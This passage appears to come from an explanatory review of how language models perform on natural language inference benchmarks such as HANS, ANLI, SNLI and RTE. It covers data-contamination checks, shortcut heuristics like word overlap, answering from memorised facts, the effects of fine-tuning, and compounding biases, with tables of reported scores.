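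The researchers found almost no overlap between HANS and the training text. Large parts of SNLI and MNLI overlapped, probably because their premises come from public texts, but removing the overlapping items did not change the scores. Nearly every ANLI item shared at least one sequence with the training text. Under the strictest definition of overlap, the full ANLI test set looked easier than the part without overlap, but that part had so few items that the researchers discounted the result.

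This is reassuring but limited evidence. The check required access to the pretraining data, so the researchers ran it on two models they had trained themselves, not on the six they had scored. The smaller of the two never rose above chance on HANS, MNLI or SNLI, so it had no inflated score to detect. Matching sequences also can't show whether the model saw the labels, which matter more than the premises.

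### Recent scores on ANLI

Scores for instruction-tuned models are scarce, partly because developers stopped reporting NLI tests. According to *Lost in Inference*, GPT-3 was the only major language model whose release paper included an NLI benchmark. In *The ROI of Small Examples*, Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026) tested six instruction-tuned models on ANLI's third round. Each prompt contained an instruction and the test pair. Some prompts also included examples, as many as the researchers allowed within 4,000 tokens. The scores are macro-F1, the average F1 across the three labels.

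| Model | No examples | Best result with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 60.0 | 66.8 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 60.5 | 64.1 |
| Phi-4 | 61.5 | 63.9 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 47.0 | 53.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 46.5 | 51.9 |
| Phi-4-mini | 45.5 | 50.4 |

The highest score came from Gemma 3 27B with 24 examples. The right-hand column somewhat overstates performance, because it gives the best of several prompts for each model. The scores without examples are all multiples of 0.5, which is unlikely for macro-F1. They may be rounded, or accuracies on a sample of 200 items, in which case the two columns aren't strictly comparable.

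*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tested larger hosted models and also deleted all the nouns from the test pairs to measure how much of its score above chance each model kept. For example, if chance is 33.3 per cent, a model that scores 80 per cent on the full text and 57 per cent without nouns has kept 23.7 of its 46.7 points above chance, or 51 per cent. ANLI scores are averages over the three rounds.

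| Model | MNLI accuracy (%) | Kept without nouns (%) | ANLI accuracy (%) | Kept without nouns (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8 | 72 | 56.1 | 24 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 56 | 71.4 | 26 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 36 | 63.6 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 49 | 57.7 | 25 |

On MNLI, RoBERTa kept more of its performance than any of the prompted models. This would be expected if it had learned MNLI's artefacts during fine-tuning, since telltale words such as "never", "because" and "some" are not nouns. On ANLI, whose writers had to fool models that had already learned those cues, all four models kept about a quarter of their performance. The smaller RTE dataset doesn't fit this pattern. A fine-tuned RoBERTa kept 19 per cent there, and the prompted models kept between 17 and 48 per cent.

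Deleting nouns from MNLI pairs also made GPT-4o favour one label more strongly. It gave its most frequent answer to 38 per cent of the intact pairs and 65 per cent of those without nouns. This preference accounted for part of the model's loss of accuracy, which fell from 28.2 to 20.9 points after correction.

GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored almost 14 points higher on ANLI than the much newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These scores may depend heavily on how researchers obtain and interpret the models' answers. Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026, so ANLI could be much easier for them than the tables suggest.

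### Overlap without MNLI training

HANS allows a more direct comparison, because models trained on MNLI failed so clearly on it. In *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles*, Sun, Kan and colleagues (2026) asked three instruction-tuned models to choose among entailment, neutral and contradiction, giving them either no examples or three from MNLI. The table compares the models' accuracy with that of Ravuru and Srivastava's MNLI-trained BERT.

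| Model | MNLI, no examples (%) | HANS, no examples (%) | HANS, three examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI | 84.6 | 52.4 | – |
| Qwen3-235B | 86.3 | 76.2 | 79.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.6 | 73.7 | 76.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.8 | 65.5 | 69.9 |

Qwen3 scores within 2 points of BERT on MNLI but 24 points higher on HANS. Llama 3.1 8B also beats BERT on HANS, even though it does much worse on MNLI. Training on other text gave these models a better grasp of word order than BERT got from MNLI.

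Overall accuracy doesn't measure how much the models still rely on the overlap shortcut. A model that is right on every entailed pair and half of the others scores 75 per cent, as does a model that is right on three quarters of each kind. Sun and colleagues ran these tests with the models' reasoning modes off, so the scores are not the best these models could do.

*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports results separately for entailed and non-entailed pairs. Its Shortcut Suite takes 3,000 pairs for each of HANS's three shortcuts and adds tests of negation, position and style. The models are now outdated, but the breakdown shows how prompting can affect accuracy on each type of pair. The table gives accuracy on MNLI and on HANS's overlap pairs.

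| Model | Prompt | MNLI (%) | Entailed (%) | Not entailed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | No examples | 85.6 | 96.7 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4 | Three examples | 83.9 | 96.7 | 99.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | No examples | 57.7 | 66.9 | 40.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | Three examples | 57.8 | 100.0 | 3.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | No examples, reasoning step by step | 60.3 | 74.4 | 69.7 |
| ChatGLM3 6B | Three examples | 35.6 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

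With three MNLI examples in the prompt, Llama 2 70B and ChatGLM3 had nearly the same HANS results, but probably for different reasons. ChatGLM3 was close to chance on MNLI, as it would be if it gave almost every pair the same label. Llama 2 scored 57.8 per cent on MNLI, so it must have used other labels there, and it predicted "entailment" specifically for pairs with full overlap. The examples seem to have made Llama 2 use the overlap shortcut much more than it had without them. A HANS score for a prompted model is therefore hard to interpret without an ordinary NLI score from the same prompt.

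Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on shortcuts, whether or not the prompt contains examples. Their Llama 2 results support this for prompts with examples, where accuracy on non-entailed overlap pairs fell from 75.3 per cent for the smallest model to 48.5 for the middle one and 3.6 for the largest. Without examples, accuracy was similar across the three sizes, at 40.0, 42.2 and 40.7 per cent.

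Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4 was right on only 73.5 per cent of the non-entailed subsequence pairs, and adding phrases such as "and green is not red" to the end of the hypothesis cut its MNLI accuracy from 85.6 to 54.3 per cent. Some of that drop may come from a flaw in the test, because a careful reader could reject one of its six phrases, "and history never change", as untrue.

Prompted models also favoured "entailment" on GLUE's diagnostic set. In *Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language Inference*, Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez (2026) prompted small models from 2024 on the set's 1,104 pairs and scored them with SuperGLUE's two labels, "entailment" and "not entailment". Phi-3 medium got 76.8 per cent right and Llama 3.2 got 60.0 per cent, barely above the 58.3 per cent that always answering "not entailment" would get. Judging from the published F1 scores, Phi-3 was right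 on about 95 per cent of the entailed pairs and 64 per cent of the others, while Llama 3.2 was right on about 87 per cent of the entailed pairs and 41 per cent of the others.

On SuperGLUE's correlation measure, those results work out to about 59 for Phi-3 and 30 for Llama 3.2, compared with 38 for the MNLI-trained BERT and 77 for crowdworkers. Phi-3's score is more than halfway from BERT's to the crowdworkers', even though Phi-3 was not fine-tuned for the test. These figures do not show how well current reasoning models would do.

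### Answering from memory

Pretraining can give a model a shortcut that training on MNLI could not. When a hypothesis states a fact learned in pretraining, the model may answer "entailment" regardless of the premise, as in the RTE pair about Boris Becker's Wimbledon title. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B for this shortcut on Levy/Holt, a dataset of short sentence pairs that mention the same two things but differ in the relation between them.

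1. They asked each model whether the hypothesis by itself was true, false or unknown. A hypothesis that the model called true counted as "attested".
2. They replaced the relation in the premise with a random one. For "George Bush is a politician from Texas", the premise "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" became "George Bush resided in Texas", which does not entail it.
3. They gave the model the new pair, after four solved examples with explanations, and counted every answer of "entailment" as an error.

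LLaMA was 1.9 times as likely to make these errors on attested hypotheses as on others, GPT-3.5 was 2.2 times as likely, and PaLM was 2.0 times as likely. A manual check found that 9.6 per cent of the random premises actually entailed their hypotheses. If those pairs were more common among attested hypotheses, the true ratios would be somewhat lower.

In a second test, McKenna and colleagues replaced the names in each example with others of the same type. "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and the inference holds for any other exporter and product. But the share of true entailments that GPT-3.5 recognised fell from 92.3 per cent to 66.5 per cent with rare names and 55.3 per cent with common ones. Having more pretraining text about a name apparently made it harder for the model to reason about that name in a new sentence.

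The effect on measured performance was large. McKenna and colleagues split the test into pairs where memory gives the right answer and pairs where it gives the wrong one, and scored each group on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Model | Levy/Holt: memory right | Levy/Holt: memory wrong | RTE-1: memory right | RTE-1: memory wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 | 8.1 | 62.1 | 37.4 |
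| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 84.6 | 47.5 |
| PaLM-540B | 79.1 | 31.5 | 87.1 | 83.4 |

The gap was smaller on RTE-1, from the first RTE challenge, and nearly absent there for PaLM. McKenna and colleagues attribute this behavior to pretraining because LLaMA and PaLM had no other training. Chan and colleagues' objections therefore apply to these two base models. But GPT-3.5, which was instruction-tuned, had the largest drop on both datasets. Instructing the models to ignore prior knowledge made little difference.

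Memory could affect results on ANLI, where many premises come from Wikipedia articles about real people and places. A model might label a pair correctly because it remembers the article, or wrongly label a hypothesis as entailed because it knows the hypothesis is true, even though it doesn't follow from the premise. Replacing the names in ANLI pairs would show how often this happens. Memory can't explain results on HANS, whose sentences are about unnamed lawyers and actors.

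McKenna and colleagues also found that the models tend to answer "entailment" when the hypothesis has more frequent wording than the premise, a bias closer to a dataset artefact than the first. General words are usually more common than specific ones, so an inference from "sprint" to "run" goes from a rarer word to a more frequent one. When the names were masked and the premises were random, the three models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to wrongly answer "entailment" if the hypothesis had the more frequent wording.

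### What fine-tuning adds

Researchers can isolate the effect of fine-tuning by testing the same model with and without it. In *How to Improve the Robustness of Closed-Source Models on NLI*, Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three commercial models on 10,000 SNLI pairs each and, for comparison, trained older models on all 550,000 pairs. None of the models in the table was trained on ANLI.

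| Model | SNLI (%) | ANLI round 1 (%) | Round 2 (%) | Round 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 92.6 | 42.9 | 29.4 | 28.3 |
| DeBERTa-large | 93.1 | 53.2 | 41.5 | 37.1 |
| Command R | 91.1 | 63.6 | 55.8 | 52.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.5 | 66.0 | 58.1 | 55.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6 | 72.7 | 64.1 | 61.5 |

All five models score within about 2 points of each other on SNLI, but the commercial models score far higher on ANLI. DeBERTa is a fairer comparison than RoBERTa, because ANLI's second and third rounds contain examples selected to fool RoBERTa models. Gemini still leads DeBERTa by 20 to 24 points.

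When given only a few examples in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini scored 7.5 points lower on SNLI than the same model fine-tuned on SNLI. However, it scored 5.1 points higher on average across a group of harder datasets, which included ANLI, and 3.4 points higher across an easier group. More fine-tuning data improved the SNLI score further but not the scores on the other two groups.

The harder group consists of the datasets on which the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored below 70 per cent, which biases that comparison against fine-tuning. But fine-tuning also did worse on the easier group, which contains the datasets on which the fine-tuned model scored well. Fine-tuning on SNLI evidently taught the model something that helps only on SNLI.

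What a model learns from a particular dataset need not be a shortcut. Stacey and colleagues point out that datasets differ in how much a premise must state. In SNLI, "The boy has one head" is accepted without explicit evidence, whereas in SciTail, a dataset of science questions, "One example of matter is water" is not always accepted. A model that learns SNLI's convention will make errors on SciTail even if it takes full account of every premise.

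Stacey and colleagues also tried to improve the training data by replacing 5 per cent of it. Adding pairs that the model was least certain about raised the average score on the harder datasets by 1.5 points, though it didn't raise the score on ANLI's third round. Adding pairs that the model had got wrong didn't help. One of the researchers disagreed with the labels of 54 per cent of a sample of those pairs, compared with 4 per cent for ordinary SNLI data, so choosing pairs the model got wrong mostly selected mislabelled ones.

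### Several biases at once

Even a model that resists each shortcut separately might fail when several point to the same wrong answer. Sun and colleagues tested this with five features that made GPT-5.1 more likely to answer "entailment":

- The hypothesis is shorter than the premise.
- It shares most of the premise's words.
- Its overall meaning is similar to that of the premise.
- One of the sentences contains a word such as "might" or "probably".
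- A male pronoun refers to someone in a mostly male occupation.

They generated 6,000 pairs that have all five features and another 6,000 that each have three of the five, chosen at random. The three labels are equally common in both sets. In one pair, the premise is that Alex, a constable, patrols the city every day to record its architecture and roads, and the hypothesis is that "he" probably patrols the city to record its architecture. The gold label is neutral because the premise doesn't establish that Alex is a man.

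| Model | Three features: direct answer / after reasoning (%) | Five features: direct answer / after reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 59.1 / 71.4 | 53.2 / 53.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 70.7 / 87.9 | 55.8 / 57.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.5 / 81.7 | 54.7 / 56.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.9 / 82.3 | 61.1 / 63.4 |

Every model did much worse with five features than with three, and Sun and colleagues conclude that simple biases reinforce one another. (Another table in their paper gives Qwen3 68.6 per cent for direct answers with three features, which would still leave a drop of 15 points.)

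The pronoun feature may account for much of the drop, however, since all the five-feature pairs contain it and only about 60 per cent of the three-feature pairs should. When Sun and colleagues tested it separately on a set with balanced labels, GPT-5.1 answered "neutral" only 6.3 per cent of the time. It must therefore have missed at least four fifths of the neutral pairs, and its accuracy can't have been above 73 per cent. The other four features had much weaker effects. With high word overlap, for instance, GPT-5.1 answered "entailment" 43.1 per cent of the time, when that was the correct answer for 33.3 per cent of the pairs.

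The gold label for those pairs is also open to dispute. Most readers would take "he" to mean Alex because the text mentions nobody else, which makes the hypothesis follow. A model that always read the pronoun this way and made no other mistakes would score 66.7 per cent on the five-feature set. With reasoning, Claude Opus 4.7 scored within about 3 points of that. This reading would also explain why reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score by 17 points with three features but only 1 with five, since reasoning can correct careless errors without necessarily changing how a model interprets a pronoun.

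Two results point to real biases as well. Without reasoning, GPT-5.1 scored 11 points below 66.7, so it also made errors on pairs where the pronoun doesn't affect the label. Sun and colleagues also found that all four models had more trouble with contradictions than with entailments. In a separate test of occupations, GPT-5.1's rate of "entailment" fell from 58.9 to 36.0 per cent when the man had a mostly female occupation, and its rate of "contradiction" rose from 34.8 to 57.7 per cent. A neutral reading of pronouns would not produce that difference. Replacing "he" with "they" in the five-feature set and relabelling the pairs would show how much the other four biases affect the models by themselves.
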